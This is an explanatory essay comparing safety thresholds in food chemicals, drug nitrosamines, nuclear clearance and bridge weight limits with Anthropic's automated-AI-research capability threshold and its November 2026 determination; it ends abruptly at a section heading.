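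Flavourings are the main deliberately added substances for which the TTC replaces toxicity tests. In 1995 an international expert committee faced about 1,200 flavourings with extremely low intakes and little or no toxicity data, and suggested a threshold as a practical solution. EFSA adopted the approach and required no toxicity data for a flavouring if its structure gave no sign that it could damage DNA and its intake was below the limit. By 2010, Serafimova and colleagues report, EFSA had evaluated more than 2,000 of the roughly 2,500 flavourings used in the EU, and it wanted more experimental data on another 400. The method can therefore handle large numbers of chemicals without passing them all, but these figures are not evidence that all the cleared flavourings are harmless, since nobody tested most of them afterwards.

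### Nitrosamines in medicines

In 2018 regulators learned that valsartan, a common drug for high blood pressure, contained the nitrosamine N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA). The NDMA had formed as a by-product when a manufacturer made the active ingredient. Companies recalled batches in many countries.

The general limit for untested impurities in drugs would not have been strict enough for NDMA. For an impurity that may damage DNA, drug regulators normally allow 1.5 µg a day. This is ten times EFSA's figure for food because they accept a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000. In rats, a daily dose of about 0.096 mg/kg of NDMA causes tumours in half the animals. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, a risk of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to a dose 50,000 times smaller. For a patient weighing 50 kg, that is:

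0.096 mg/kg ÷ 50,000 × 50 kg = 0.000096 mg = 96 ng a day

A nanogram (ng) is a billionth of a gram, so the general limit of 1,500 ng is nearly 16 times too high for NDMA.

Toxicologists already knew that nitrosamines were exceptions, and the guidelines for drug impurities excluded them. But an exclusion helps only if someone finds out that the excluded substance is present. Manufacturers did not routinely test valsartan for the nitrosamine NDMA, so the exclusion did not protect patients.

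The problem was much wider than one drug. AgencyIQ's *With all nitrosamines deadlines passed, EMA updates its guidelines* cites a study of more than 12,000 drugs in which 40.4% of the active ingredients could in principle turn into nitrosamines. Most of these nitrosamines had no animal cancer data. Regulators could fall back on a default limit of 18 ng a day for the whole group, which still heads the list in the Australian regulator TGA's *Established acceptable intake for nitrosamines in medicines* (2023). But such a strict limit can force companies to withdraw drugs that patients need, possibly because of an impurity that is only weakly carcinogenic. *Determining recommended acceptable intake limits for N-nitrosamine impurities in pharmaceuticals*, by Kruhlak, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), reports that nitrosamines had already affected the global drug supply.

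In 2023, regulators in Europe and the United States adopted limits for untested nitrosamines based on their structure. The European Medicines Agency's *Carcinogenic Potency Categorisation Approach for N-nitrosamines* (2023) sorts these compounds into five categories.

| Category | Limit (ng a day) | Predicted strength as a carcinogen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | High |
| 2 | 100 | No stronger than NDMA or NNK, two potent nitrosamines that scientists have tested thoroughly |
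| 3 | 400 | About a quarter of category 2 |
| 4 | 1,500 | Low, for example because the body activates it only with difficulty |
| 5 | 1,500 | The body should not activate it, or the product should not react with DNA |

The categories follow from a theory of how nitrosamines cause cancer. The body's enzymes attack one of the two carbon atoms next to the nitrogen that carries the nitroso group, and the molecule then breaks down into a fragment that can damage DNA. Some structural features hinder this reaction or help the body clear the molecule first. Assessors add points for these features and subtract points for features that make the reaction easier, so a higher score means a weaker carcinogen.

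The nitrosamines that can form from the drugs desloratadine and lorcaserin have limits that differ by a factor of 22 because of a slightly different ring and one side group. Both compounds get 1 point for having two hydrogen atoms on each of the carbons next to the nitroso group. In the desloratadine compound, the nitroso group sits in a ring of six atoms, which adds 2 points. Its total of 3 puts it in category 3, with a limit of 400 ng. In the lorcaserin compound, the ring has seven atoms, which adds only 1 point, and a small side group attached to the ring subtracts 1. Its total of 1 puts it in category 1, with a limit of 18 ng.

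The new limits relaxed the old default for many compounds. *Revisiting the Landscape of Potential Small and Drug Substance Related Nitrosamines* (2023) applied the categories to thousands of nitrosamines that could form from drugs and their impurities. Most of those formed from secondary amines, which have one hydrogen atom on the nitrogen, fell in categories 4 and 5, where the limit is 83 times the old default. Those formed from tertiary amines, which have no hydrogen there, were spread more evenly across the categories, and a substantial number had limits of 18 or 100 ng.

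These limits rest on less evidence than the Cramer classes do. The developers used 84 nitrosamines, and for some they had only a rough ranking of strength or a comparison with a related compound. The theory partly makes up for this by giving a reason to expect a particular feature to matter. But the theory covers only nitrosamines that cause cancer in this way, and the method excludes several related groups, such as nitrosoureas. EMA describes the approach as conservative and expects to revise the scores and the limits.

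Evidence about a particular nitrosamine can also replace its predicted limit. *The New Annex to EMA's Question and Answer Document* says companies should calculate a limit from animal cancer studies if adequate ones exist. Otherwise they start from the limit for the nitrosamine's structural category. They may use a limit of 1,500 ng if the nitrosamine tests negative in an enhanced Ames test, which looks for mutations in bacteria. In some cases they can derive a limit from a well-tested related chemical. EMA was still adding substances to its list of limits in December 2025, according to the trade notice *CMDh/EMA*.

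### Clearing slightly radioactive material

Dismantling a nuclear power plant can leave thousands of tonnes of barely radioactive steel and concrete. A regulator can release this material from radiation rules through a process called clearance. Under generic clearance, the new owner may reuse, recycle or bury it without restriction. *Application of the Concept of Clearance*, a 2023 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains how to set clearance limits and check that material meets them.

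The starting point is that cleared material should give nobody more than about 10 microsieverts (µSv) a year in reasonably foreseeable circumstances. The sievert measures radiation dose by the biological harm it can do, and 10 µSv is about 1% of the 1,000 µSv that the IAEA treats as typical of natural background radiation. In unlikely circumstances, the dose is allowed to reach 1,000 µSv.

Nobody can measure this dose before releasing the material, so the experts who set the limits calculated it from scenarios. For example, a driver might transport ten tonnes of the material by truck, or a family might drink from a well beside a landfill that contains it. The calculations include radiation from outside the body, dust people inhale, and food and water they swallow. They cover more than 250 artificial radionuclides, which are radioactive forms of chemical elements.

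Suppose that material contains one becquerel per gram (Bq/g) of some radionuclide, meaning that one atom decays each second in every gram. Suppose also that it would give a person 80 µSv a year in the worst realistic scenario and 4,000 µSv in the worst unlikely one. The two criteria then give:

10 / 80 = 0.125 Bq/g

1,000 / 4,000 = 0.25 Bq/g

The IAEA takes the lower value and rounds it to the nearest power of ten, which gives a limit of 0.1 Bq/g. Rounding can move a limit by a factor of about three in either direction. The IAEA accepts this because the models do not justify more precision and many of their assumptions are cautious. For instance, many of the unlikely scenarios assume that a person is exposed to undiluted material for all 8,760 hours of the year.

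Material often contains several radionuclides, and it could pass every separate limit while giving a total dose that is too high. The IAEA therefore requires it to satisfy a sum rule:

Σ(Cᵢ / Lᵢ) ≤ 1

Cᵢ is the concentration of each radionuclide and Lᵢ is its limit. Each fraction is the share of the permitted dose that one radionuclide uses up. Cobalt-60 and caesium-137, both common in nuclear waste, each have a limit of 0.1 Bq/g. For steel with 0.04 Bq/g of cobalt-60 and 0.05 Bq/g of caesium-137, the sum is:

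0.04 / 0.1 + 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9

The steel passes. If it also contained 0.02 Bq/g of a third radionuclide with the same limit, the sum would be 1.1 and the steel would fail, although each concentration would be well below its own limit. The rule is somewhat cautious, because different people may receive the highest doses from different radionuclides.

The IAEA based its limits for natural radionuclides, such as those that come from uranium, on the concentrations found in materials around the world. A dose criterion of 10 µSv would make little sense for these radionuclides, since ordinary soil and rock can give people much higher doses. Each radionuclide has to meet its limit separately.

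Unlike an assessor who uses the TTC, the operator of a nuclear site has to measure the item itself. The IAEA gives the example of a metal sheet 0.8 cm thick, with a density of 7.8 g/cm³ and 0.4 Bq of cobalt-60 on each square centimetre of one side. Spread over the metal beneath it, this comes to:

0.4 / (0.8 × 7.8) = 0.064 Bq/g

The sheet meets the limit of 0.1 Bq/g. If both sides had the same contamination, it would have 0.128 Bq/g and fail. A regulator may set a separate limit for surfaces, because contamination there can rub off on people who handle the metal.

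This example averages the radioactivity over the sheet, and for larger batches the operator may average over a few hundred kilograms to about a tonne. Averaging could hide dangerous spots, so regulators usually cap concentrations within a batch at about ten times the average, and the operator must remove small, highly radioactive particles before the process begins. Mixing material with clean rubble lowers the concentration but leaves the total radioactivity unchanged. The IAEA says that operators should not deliberately do this to get below the limit, unless a regulator approves it in an exceptional case.

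The limits also do not apply to food, drinking water or animal feed. They may not suit very large quantities of soil, because in the model, the soil mixes with other material after release.

### What dose limits require

The TTC depends on having many tested members of each class. Class II had only 28, which is too few to say much about its most toxic chemicals. If chemists chose 28 members of a class at random, the chance that none of them belonged to the most toxic 5% would be:

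0.95²⁸ ≈ 24%

For the 448 chemicals in class III, the corresponding chance is about one in ten billion. In 2012, EFSA's scientific committee recommended that assessors treat class II chemicals as if they were in class III, because class II was based on so few substances. A later expert workshop advised keeping class II for now, and the 2019 guidance follows that advice.

Setting clearance limits doesn't require a sample of tested scrap. A cobalt-60 atom emits the same radiation in a steel pipe as in a concrete block, so once experts know how cobalt-60 affects people, they can calculate the dose from objects nobody has studied. But they have to identify all the important ways people might come into contact with the material. If they miss one, the limit may be too high for every item it covers.

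Both methods also need a dose that someone can measure or estimate well. For the TTC, this means knowing the chemical's structure, how much of it is in food and how much of that food people eat. On a nuclear site, some radionuclides are hard to detect, and operators may estimate them from one that is easier to detect, such as cobalt-60, if the two occur in a steady ratio. The IAEA warns that this ratio can differ between parts of a site and can change after cleaning. It may also ask for a few measurements to confirm records indicating that material has never been contaminated. Once the dose is known, the same limit applies wherever the chemical or scrap ends up, unlike the safe weight of a truck, which depends on the bridge.

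Exceptions need as much attention as doses, because nobody can check an unidentified substance against a list of dangerous groups. EFSA faces this problem with recycled plastic, which may contain unknown contaminants from earlier use. It treats them all as if they could damage DNA and expects the recycling process to remove enough to keep people's intake below 0.0025 µg/kg a day. This precaution does not cover the potent carcinogens on the excluded list, for which even that limit may be too high.

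Finally, small doses can add up. Suppose that a pesticide leaves three class III breakdown products in a crop, and that a consumer takes in 0.6 µg/kg of each per day. Each is below the limit of 1.5 µg/kg, but the total of 1.8 µg/kg is above it. Under EFSA's guidance on pesticides, assessors should therefore add such intakes together unless there is good scientific reason to think that the chemicals act differently. They should also include the same chemical from other sources, such as veterinary medicines, though More and colleagues acknowledge that the data are often missing. The IAEA's limit of 10 µSv already makes some allowance for the chance that one person will encounter several cleared objects. A hundred sources of that size would give someone 1,000 µSv in a year.

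## Weight limits for trucks and bridges

In the United States, a truck can legally cross most Interstate highway bridges without an engineer studying that truck. Its operator only has to know how much it weighs and where its axles are. Weight limits work because engineers have studied the bridges.

### The bridge formula

Congress enacted the federal bridge formula in 1975. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Bridge Formula Weights* (2019), it sets the maximum weight W, in pounds, that any group of two or more consecutive axles may carry:

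W = 500[LN/(N − 1) + 12N + 36]

L is the distance in feet between the outer axles of the group, and N is the number of axles in it. For a truck with five axles and 51 feet between the first and the last:

W = 500 × (51 × 5/4 + 12 × 5 + 36) = 79,875 pounds

Officials round this to the nearest 500 pounds, which gives 80,000. That is also the federal cap on a truck's total weight, so making this truck longer would not let it carry more. A single axle has a separate limit of 20,000 pounds, and a tandem (a set of axles close together) has a limit of 34,000 pounds.

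A truck's length matters because the truck bends the bridge beneath it. The bending moment, a force multiplied by a distance, determines how much stress this causes. If two axles carrying 17,000 pounds each cross a 40-foot span 4 feet apart, the bending moment reaches about 307,000 foot-pounds at the worst position. If the same axles are 20 feet apart, it reaches only about 191,000 foot-pounds.

A truck can satisfy the formula as a whole and still break it in the middle. The Federal Highway Administration gives the example of a five-axle truck with 12,000 pounds on the front axle and 17,000 on each of the others:

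| Axles | Distance (feet) | Actual weight (pounds) | Permitted weight (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 20 | 46,000 | 51,000 |
| 1 to 5 | 51 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 2 to 5 | 35 | 68,000 | 65,500 |

The last group is too heavy, so the operator must remove some of the load or move the axles further apart. One more foot would be enough, but only because the law makes an exception for two consecutive tandems, which may carry 68,000 pounds together if their outer axles are at least 36 feet apart. The formula would allow 66,000.

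Each truck affects each bridge differently. A state could in principle compare every truck with every bridge, but the Federal Highway Administration explains that regulators needed a single standard that was easy to enforce.

### How much overstress is acceptable

Engineers design a bridge for a hypothetical truck that represents the traffic the bridge will carry. Most US bridges of the past half century were designed for the HS20, which has three axles and weighs 72,000 pounds. Some older or minor bridges were designed for the H15, which weighs only 30,000 pounds.

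A legal truck may stress a bridge more than the truck it was designed for. *Bridge Formula Development* (Noel, James and colleagues, 1985) explains that engineers have traditionally accepted stresses 5% above the design level on HS20 bridges and 30% above it on H15 bridges. They expect HS20 bridges to last their full design life but tolerate a shorter life for H15 bridges, which they expect to replace sooner. These percentages are a compromise between the demand for heavier trucks and the cost of wearing out bridges.

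Overstress of this kind does not mean a bridge is about to fall. The usual design stress is 55% of the yield stress, the level at which steel begins to deform permanently. A stress 5% above the design level is therefore about 58% of yield, and one 30% above it is about 72%.

Noel and colleagues found that the federal formula did not always keep stresses within a specified level, and proposed a replacement that would. HS20 bridges were stronger than the trucks of 50 years earlier required, but the Federal Highway Administration reports that heavier trucks have since used up most of this safety margin. Many states also issue permits for trucks above the federal limits, and some of these trucks travel almost as freely as ordinary ones.

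### Rating each bridge

Engineers find out what a particular bridge can carry by calculating its load rating. The equation appears in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008):

RF = (C − A₁ × DL) / (A₂ × LL)

RF is the rating factor, and C is the capacity of one part of the bridge, such as a beam. DL is the effect of the dead load, the weight of the bridge itself. LL is the effect of the live load, here a particular kind of truck. A₁ and A₂ are safety factors. The top line is the capacity left for traffic after supporting the bridge's own weight, and the bottom line is the capacity the truck needs.

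Suppose that a beam has a capacity of 900 units, that the bridge's own weight uses 400, and that a 40-ton truck adds 300. With illustrative safety factors of 1.25 for dead load and 1.6 for live load:

RF = (900 − 1.25 × 400) / (1.6 × 300) = 400 / 480 = 0.83

A factor below 1 means the beam cannot carry this truck with the required margin, so the state must post a lower limit, here about 0.83 × 40 = 33 tons. A road crew might later add a layer of concrete that raises the dead load from 400 to 480 units. The factor would then fall to 300 / 480 = 0.63 and the limit to 25 tons, even though the trucks and the beam had not changed.

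A bridge's rating should be that of its weakest point. States calculate ratings at two levels of stress. A bridge can withstand the inventory level, 55% of yield, indefinitely. The operating level, 75% of yield, is the most that engineers will permit, and it determines whether a bridge needs a posted limit. Minnesota's rating manual calls for a new calculation after repairs, damage, corrosion or a change in the law on truck weights.

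*Assigned Load Ratings* (Lwin, 2011) discusses a provision that lets engineers assign a rating to certain bridges based on the load they were designed for, without a new calculation. This saves effort, but any mistake in the design carries over into the rating.

With the ratings and the formula, a truck can be certified without anyone studying it. Checking the membership claim, that the truck is within the limits, takes only a scale and a tape measure. The coverage claim, that bridges can safely carry trucks within those limits, rests on the bridge ratings, and signs warn drivers where the ordinary limit does not apply. AI developers have no equivalent of the scale, because a model's test scores depend on how its capabilities are elicited.

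### Why load and strength get separate factors

If engineers used a single safety factor, such as requiring every bridge to be 1.6 times as strong as its total load, they would treat some very different bridges as equally safe. Suppose two bridges each have a strength of 1,000 units and a load of 600. The heavy bridge's own weight makes up 500 units of its load and traffic makes up 100, while the light bridge has 100 units from its own weight and 500 from traffic.

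Both bridges are 1.67 times as strong as their load. If trucks became twice as heavy, however, the load on the heavy bridge would rise to 700 and the load on the light one to 1,100, more than it can bear. Separate factors reveal this difference. If the engineer multiplies dead load by 1.25 and traffic by 1.6, and counts only 900 units of strength to allow for weak steel or corrosion, the results are:

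Heavy bridge: 1.25 × 500 + 1.6 × 100 = 785, which is below 900

Light bridge: 1.25 × 100 + 1.6 × 500 = 925, which is above 900

Traffic gets the larger factor because engineers can calculate a bridge's weight from its plans, but they cannot know what trucks will cross it in 30 years.

They can choose these factors by estimating how much loads and strengths vary. *Bridge Overstress Criteria* (1995), a study by the City College of New York, examined the effects of aiming for a safety index of 2.5. In its simplest form, this index is the gap between average strength and average load, divided by the standard deviation of that gap. If strength averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100, and load averages 600 with a standard deviation of 125, the index is:

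(1,000 − 600) / √(100² + 125²) ≈ 2.5

If strength and load are independent and normally distributed, the load has about a 0.6% chance of exceeding the strength. The real probability can be very different, because the calculation leaves out design mistakes and unexpected kinds of trucks.

### Trucks that obey the formula and overload the bridge

The bridge formula allows a truck to weigh more if it has more axles. A truck with 30 feet between its outer axles may weigh 62,000 pounds if it has four axles and 77,500 if it has seven. This makes sense for a road surface, since each axle presses on it less, but a short bridge has to carry all seven axles at once.

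Suppose that the seven-axle truck spreads its 77,500 pounds evenly, with 5 feet between axles, so that each carries about 11,071 pounds. When it is in the middle of a 40-foot span, each end of the span supports half the weight, and the bending moment is:

38,750 × 20 − 11,071 × (5 + 10 + 15) ≈ 443,000 foot-pounds

An ordinary 80,000-pound truck and trailer, with 52 feet between its outer axles, causes at most about 332,000 foot-pounds of bending on the same span. Its rear axles are not yet on the span when the front ones bend it most. The shorter truck bends the span a third more, although it is lighter and both trucks satisfy the formula. The difference shrinks on longer spans, but more than half of the bridges in the country have spans under 60 feet, according to a county engineer's page, *Federal Bridge Formula*.

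Trucks of this kind became common enough to be given their own name, specialised hauling vehicles, which include dump trucks, construction vehicles and refuse trucks. TxDOT's *Specialized Hauling Vehicle (SHV) Load Ratings* explains that some of their axles can be raised or lowered. In the example, a driver who raised one of the inner axles would reduce the permitted weight from 77,500 to 72,000 pounds without removing any load. An inspector therefore has to check how many axles are on the ground as well as how many the truck has.

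The bridge ratings could have revealed the problem, but engineers had calculated them for other trucks. States commonly used three standard types defined by AASHTO, the association of state highway officials, which were meant to represent all legal traffic. In 2007 *Legal Truck Loads and AASHTO Legal Loads for Posting* (NCHRP Report 575) identified the short trucks with many axles in use and determined which of them overstressed bridges. According to the summary in a later Ohio report, *Assessment of Bridges of Specialized Hauling Vehicle Requirement* (2019), trucks that satisfied the formula could cause forces up to 22% greater than those from the HS20 design truck, and in some cases more than 50% greater than those from AASHTO's three standard types.

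On a bridge where traffic accounts for half the design stress, a 22% greater live load raises the total stress by 11%, about twice the traditional allowance for HS20 bridges. This would probably shorten the bridge's life rather than make it collapse. The 50% increase is more worrying for weak bridges. A bridge with a rating factor of 1.2 for the standard truck types needs no posted limit, but for a truck that causes 50% more force, the factor falls to 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8, which is low enough to require one.

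In November 2013 the Federal Highway Administration told states to rate bridges for specialized hauling vehicles too. *Load Rating of Specialized Hauling Vehicles* (Krolak, 2013) exempted states that banned these trucks or whose own standard trucks already covered their effects. States had to re-rate the bridges of most concern, generally those with a span of 200 feet or less and a rating factor below 1.3, by the end of 2017, and the rest by the end of 2022. Some of the rest may also have needed a lower weight limit, since a rating factor of 1.35 would fall to 0.9 under a truck that caused 50% more force.

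Krolak's memorandum also let states first rate a bridge for a hypothetical truck at least as demanding as four models of specialised hauling vehicle, which have four to seven axles. If the rating factor is 1 or more, engineers need not check the four models separately. According to TxDOT, a bridge that passes can carry every legal single-unit truck that satisfies the formula. This supports a coverage claim much better than the three standard types did, because it starts from what the rule permits instead of the trucks engineers expected to see.

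Engineers had known about this weakness for decades. When researchers first recommended the formula, a footnote to their table barred certain short trucks with many axles from H15 bridges because they would exceed the 30% allowance. The replacement that Noel and colleagues proposed in 1985 ignored the number of axles and would have lowered the limit for four or more axles close together. An older policy, which state highway officials adopted in 1946, had also depended on length alone:

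W = 1,025(L + 24) − 3L²

For a truck with 30 feet between its outer axles, this gives a limit of 52,650 pounds, whether it has four axles or seven, so adding axles would not have raised the limit. But the 1985 proposal would have allowed heavier loads on most trucks of ordinary length, which would have increased wear on road surfaces.

The formula allowed more weight on more axles, so the makers of these trucks had good reason to add axles and could do so without cheating. People who design products can adapt to the rules, whereas a food chemical does not change its structure in response to a regulator's limit. A limit derived from existing products may therefore fail for the products it encourages. AI developers can respond to compute thresholds in the same way, for example through distillation.

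Legislators can also allow new kinds of trucks on existing bridges, as Congress did when it exempted emergency vehicles from the ordinary weight limits in the FAST Act. The Federal Highway Administration (2018) warned that these vehicles can affect some bridges more than earlier legal trucks did, so states had to include them in their bridge ratings.

### The Interstate 35W bridge

On 1 August 2007, the Interstate 35W bridge over the Mississippi River in Minneapolis collapsed in the evening traffic, killing 13 people and injuring 145. The National Transportation Safety Board traced the collapse to the bridge's gusset plates, the flat pieces of steel that join the beams of a truss. The plates at the joints that failed first were half an inch thick and should have been about an inch. The design firm knew how to calculate the stresses in such plates but had not done all the necessary calculations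 for the main trusses.

Minnesota's lowest recorded rating for the bridge from 1983 onwards was 53.6 tons. Even that gave a factor of 1.49 (53.6 / 36) for the 36-ton truck the state used, so the bridge had no posted limit. Between 1979 and 1995 the rating rose from 55.1 to 59.4 tons, although the bridge had not become stronger. Officials attributed the increase to a change in the method of calculation.

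None of these ratings included the gusset plates. Engineers generally assumed the plates were stronger than the beams they joined, and the Board knew of no earlier highway bridge collapse caused by badly designed gusset plates. AASHTO's guidance did not tell engineers to check them, and the common rating programs left them out. Officials believed the weakest part of the bridge was an approach span. Investigators found no rating of the truss on file.

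The Board's figures allow a rough estimate of a proper rating. The plates provided about half the resistance that the design load required. In the diagonal beam that first broke loose, the load at collapse was about 5% above the design load, and the bridge's original weight made up 73% of the load at collapse. The original weight alone was thus 0.73 × 1.05, or about 77%, of the design load. Since the plates could properly carry only about 50%, the top line of the rating equation would have been negative, and no truck would have been light enough to pass. The bridge still stood for 40 years because the calculated capacity of steel is set below the point at which it actually fails.

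The load in that beam had several sources:

| Source | Share of the load at collapse |
|---|---|
| Original weight of the bridge | 73% |
| Thicker road deck, added in 1977 | 13% |
| New barriers, added in 1998 | 5% |
| Road surface removed during the 2007 repairs | −3% |
| Traffic | 2% |
| Construction materials, equipment and vehicles | 11% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

A lower weight limit for trucks would have made little difference, since traffic contributed only 2% of the load. The construction materials and equipment mattered more. They added about 3% to the weight of the bridge but 11% to the load in the beam, because workers had put them close together, directly above the weak joints. After the collapse, Minnesota's engineers found that the bridge should have been able to carry this extra load, but their analysis also left out the gusset plates.

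Inspectors examined the bridge every year, more often than federal rules required, and had rated its condition as poor since 1991. But the rust and other faults behind that rating did not cause the collapse. Photographs from 1999 and 2003 show that some of the plates that caused it had already bent. An inspection engineer had reportedly noticed the bending but believed it dated from the bridge's construction, and no inspection report mentioned it.

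The Board recommended that engineers rate new bridges before they open and include gusset plates when rating truss bridges like this one. Minnesota had already begun to examine its other truss bridges. Inspectors found gusset plates on the DeSoto Bridge in St. Cloud that had probably been bent since 1957, and the state closed the bridge in March 2008.

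## Anthropic's AI research threshold, declared met on a forecast

In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its capability threshold for automated AI research, although it had not found that any existing model crossed it. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models.

### Two routes to the threshold

The threshold concerns AI systems that could do the work of a large team of top researchers, or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic worries about any field where very fast progress could threaten international security, including energy and weapons development. For now it assesses only AI research. Its models are probably best suited to that field, and progress there could bring every other dangerous capability sooner.

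Anthropic can meet the threshold by either of two routes. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. The doubling has to hold against the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also against the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
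- Automation of research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

The policy illustrates the doubling with effective compute. Suppose a company uses 3 times as much training compute in a normal year and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company that doubles its rate of progress achieves an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one. At k times the normal pace, effective compute grows by a factor of 9ᵏ per year.

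In April 2026 Anthropic reworded this part of the policy because readers could have taken it to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. Productivity and the pace of AI progress can grow at very different rates, since a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but nobody has suggested that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast.

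### From "less than a factor of 2" to a determination

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it liked. Its first Risk Report nevertheless called the risk from automated research very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

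The next Risk Report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In it, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic seemed less confident in this rating because its models now scored too high on its best task-based tests for the tests to be informative.

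The public version of the August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the company also considered a figure above 2 plausible.

METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

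An estimate so close to the threshold could hardly show which side of it the true figure was on. If the estimate's error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic suspected that the estimate was too high, which would lower this chance somewhat. With that error, the company would have needed an estimate of about 1.5 or less to be 95% confident of being below the threshold.

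On the same day, METR published the results of a wider investigation at Anthropic that lasted about 11 weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems developing better AI systems.) METR judged that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

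These figures are easier to compare when converted into yearly growth, using the normal rate from the policy's example:

| Pace compared with normal | Yearly growth in effective compute | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9× | The policy's example |
| 1.3 | 17× | A low value that would not surprise METR |
| 1.9 | 65× | METR's estimate from benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
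| 1.97 | 76× | METR's calculation from the private August report |
| 2 | 81× | The threshold |
| 3 | 729× | A high value that would not surprise METR |

Meanwhile Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and described the threshold in its filings with the US stock-market regulator. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of that description. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had made this mistake before and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

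On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, a document that sets out a model's test results and risks, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. The next day, in a new version of the filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

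Some observers thought Anthropic should have gone further. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already written that the company had crossed the threshold, on her reading of METR's findings and the policy. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes the system card's conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic has published little about how it reached the determination, and Zinner found no announcement of it outside the filing. On 5 November Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, had promised a report within weeks on how fast the company was progressing and where it stood against its policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). As of December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published that report.

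### A threshold for a company's progress

The system card and the filing can both be right because a membership claim concerns one model, while the second route measures how quickly a company's successive models improve. That rate also depends on the company's staff, its chips and how it uses the models it has. If another company used Mythos 5.2 only to answer customers' questions, the model would not contribute to that company's research.

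For the same reason, a finding about a released model can miss most of the danger. Much of the acceleration at Anthropic came from models it had not released, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Mowshowitz reports that adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so a study of only the public models would have underestimated it.

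Anthropic's policy requires the company to obtain an external review when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the automated research threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its models has crossed it, this requirement may not apply. Anthropic would still find it hard to refuse a review, because another passage describes plans for external review of Risk Reports once the threshold is met. But since the threshold concerns the company's progress, the requirement should not depend on identifying a particular model that crossed it.

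### Why wait for the data, and why not

Zinner quotes an admission in the filing that much of the evidence is "derived from lagging indicators". A benchmark score can still be low when a company's research speeds up, because the faster research has not yet produced a model.

Suppose a capability index normally rises one point a month, and the pace doubles at the start of January. The company finishes a model every three months, and each score could be off by 4 points in either direction. The model finished at the end of March scores 3 points above the old trend, which could easily be chance. The one finished at the end of June scores 6 points above it, which is stronger evidence that the pace has changed. But by then the company has made a normal year's progress in six months, and any safeguards it adds will be late.

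Other measures, such as staff surveys or spending on AI agents, may change sooner. METR saw both kinds of data but found the staff's reports hard to interpret. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned later in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement is also becoming harder in general. A company that insisted on firm evidence might therefore wait a long time for it.

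A forecast avoids the delay, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and that the filing does not identify those models or give the acceleration Anthropic expected from them. McCandlish defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers unable to tell whether the forecast was made carefully.

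METR's access helps, but METR examined the acceleration before Anthropic announced its determination and has not endorsed the forecast behind it. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to the news report *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI companies give it access to their models.

There is also evidence that the forecast could be wrong. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much slower progress on real research. He could not test this at Anthropic because the company has not released comparable data. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole. If progress on messier work has been slower, the overall acceleration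 could be well below 2.

### Adding safeguards and omitting tests

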